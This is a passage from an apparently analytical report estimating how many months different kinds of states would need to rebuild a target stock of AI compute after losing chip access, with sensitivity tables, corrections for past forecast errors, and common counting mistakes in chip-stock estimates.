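| Seized locked chips made usable | 0 | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Months to take over an existing site | – | – | 1 | Assumed |

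The starting stocks are planned chips that have not yet been delivered. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, so the chips may arrive late. They also help only if they arrive unlocked.

With the middle inputs, the state needs 11 months. By then it has about 83,000 H100e running, and the target has fallen to the same number. With the low inputs, it needs 31 months. With the high inputs, it only has to take over one large site, which might take a month, though keeping the site running without its foreign operators could be harder.

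The state can't reach 10% of the world's stock in any of the three versions. Building its own chip industry wouldn't help, because its first fab would take five years or more to start producing. By then, a tenth of the world's stock would be over 200 million H100e if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year.

| State | 150,000 H100e: low, middle, high inputs | 10% of world stock: low, middle, high inputs |
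|---|---|---|
| Designer and fab | 29, 16 and 8 months | Never, never, 20 months only if world growth slows to 1.5-fold |
| China | 12, 6 and 3 months | Never, never, already there but only for about 17 months |
| Rich, no chip industry | 31, 11 and 1 months | Never in any version |

"Never" applies only while these growth rates last. The low and high results are rather extreme because they depend on everything going badly or everything going well at once.

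All these times end when the cluster starts running. Training a new model would take at least another 100 days, plus time for trial runs.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the new rebuild time for the fixed target when one middle input changes and the others stay the same. It leaves out China, whose rebuild time depends almost entirely on the assumed time to gather its chips.

| Change | Designer and fab | Rich, no chip industry |
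|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 11 months |
| Power available from the start | 14 | 11 |
| First servers after 20 months instead of 9 | 24 | – |
| Half as many new chips per month | 16 | 14 |
| Twice as many new chips per month | 16 | 8 |
| No stock at the start | 16 | 16 |
| Installation takes 6 months instead of 3 | 17 | 13 |
| Utilization of 30% instead of 40% | 16 | 14 |
| Compute needed halves every 8 months | 16 | 9 |
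| Compute needed halves every 18 months | 16 | 13 |
| No gain from better algorithms | 18 | 25 |
| Target of 1.5 million H100e instead of 150,000 | 25 | 37 |

For the state with a fab, the rebuild time depends mostly on how long the redesign takes and when the power is ready, because the chips arrive quickly once production starts. Doubling chip output would not change the rebuild time. The government would save two months if it emptied a data center full of locked chips and put the new ones there.

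The rich state's rebuild time depends on almost every factor, because the state collects chips slowly. Its largest risk is losing access to better algorithms, which would more than double that time. A state should take that risk seriously if it has just broken with the countries where most leading AI companies are based.

Seizing locked chips may not shorten the rebuild time much. Suppose the rich state starts with no unlocked chips but seizes 100,000 locked H100s. If its engineers need a year to learn to unlock them and then unlock 200 a day, its rebuild time falls from 16 months to 14. If the state instead starts with the original unlocked stock of 45,000 H100e, the seized chips don't help, because it reaches the target before the first one is unlocked.

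The growth of the world's stock matters most for the 10% target, but a large legal purchase could also change China's result. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Adding those chips to the middle case would give China 5.7 million H100e at the end of 2026, just over 10% of the world's stock.

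### Correcting for past errors

The cases already include two corrections based on the record of earlier forecasts. China's low and high output figures are half and double the central estimate, and its middle case assumes a little smuggling continues after the locks arrive.

Buying ahead requires a bigger correction. An estimate that counts only from the day of the break leaves out chips bought beforehand. If the rich state had four months' warning, as Huawei did before the HBM controls, and bought 40,000 H100e a month, it would start with an extra 160,000 H100e, some of them not yet installed. Its rebuild time would fall from 11 months to one or two.

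Correcting for new technology, by contrast, would put the 10% target even further away, because China may need until 2029 or 2030 to make as much HBM as analysts expect for 2028. It wouldn't affect the fixed target, which China can reach with chips it already has.

Huawei's Horinger site gives a rough check on the method. Work began there in October 2023, and Epoch AI projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100e in February 2028, more than four years later. That is below the target before any reduction for better algorithms. If the compute needed halves every 13 months and Huawei's chips do half the useful work of H100s, the site passed the target in August 2026, after 34 months. The low case for a state with a fab is somewhat shorter, at 29 months. Huawei wasn't racing to fill one site, so a state in a hurry could probably be faster.

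### Common mistakes

It is easy to count the same chips twice. Epoch AI's two estimates of smuggling into China, for example, describe the same chips, so adding them would nearly double the total. China's stock at the end of 2025 already includes the chips smuggled in that year, so they shouldn't be counted again as new supply. The rented chips in ChinaTalk's headline figure count toward the stock of the countries where they are located.

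Mixing units can produce badly wrong totals. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes data charts, lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. That total exceeds the estimate for the whole world's stock at the end of 2025, and it implies over 120 H100e per chip, when Nvidia's B200 provides about 2.5. At the B200's rating, 188,000 chips would provide about 470,000 H100e. For power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the maximum for the chips alone and notes that a data center draws roughly twice as much, so a planner who relied on the chip figure would build only about half the power the state needs.

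Deliveries often lag far behind announcements. Only a small share of the H200s the United States cleared for sale to China had reached the mainland by November 2026. Chinese customs officials had orders to block the chips, and in April the US Commerce Secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central. In August TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still called successful shipments highly uncertain.

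Forecasters also forget how long a wafer takes to become part of a running cluster. Epoch AI made two timing adjustments to its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM. It treated wafer capacity forecasts as year-end rates rather than annual averages, and it allowed five months from wafer to finished chip. Together these cut the estimate from about 480,000 H100e to 120,000. Component figures can mislead in the same way, since Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns memory and dies to the quarter when manufacturers used them, which is before the quarter when the chips were sold.

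Installation adds a further delay. Of the 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming installation took one quarter. If it took two, the estimate falls to 12 million. China's 1.9 million H100e would be 9.5% of the 20 million bought and nearly 16% of the 12 million running. For a consistent comparison, an analyst should either include uninstalled chips in both totals or exclude them from both.
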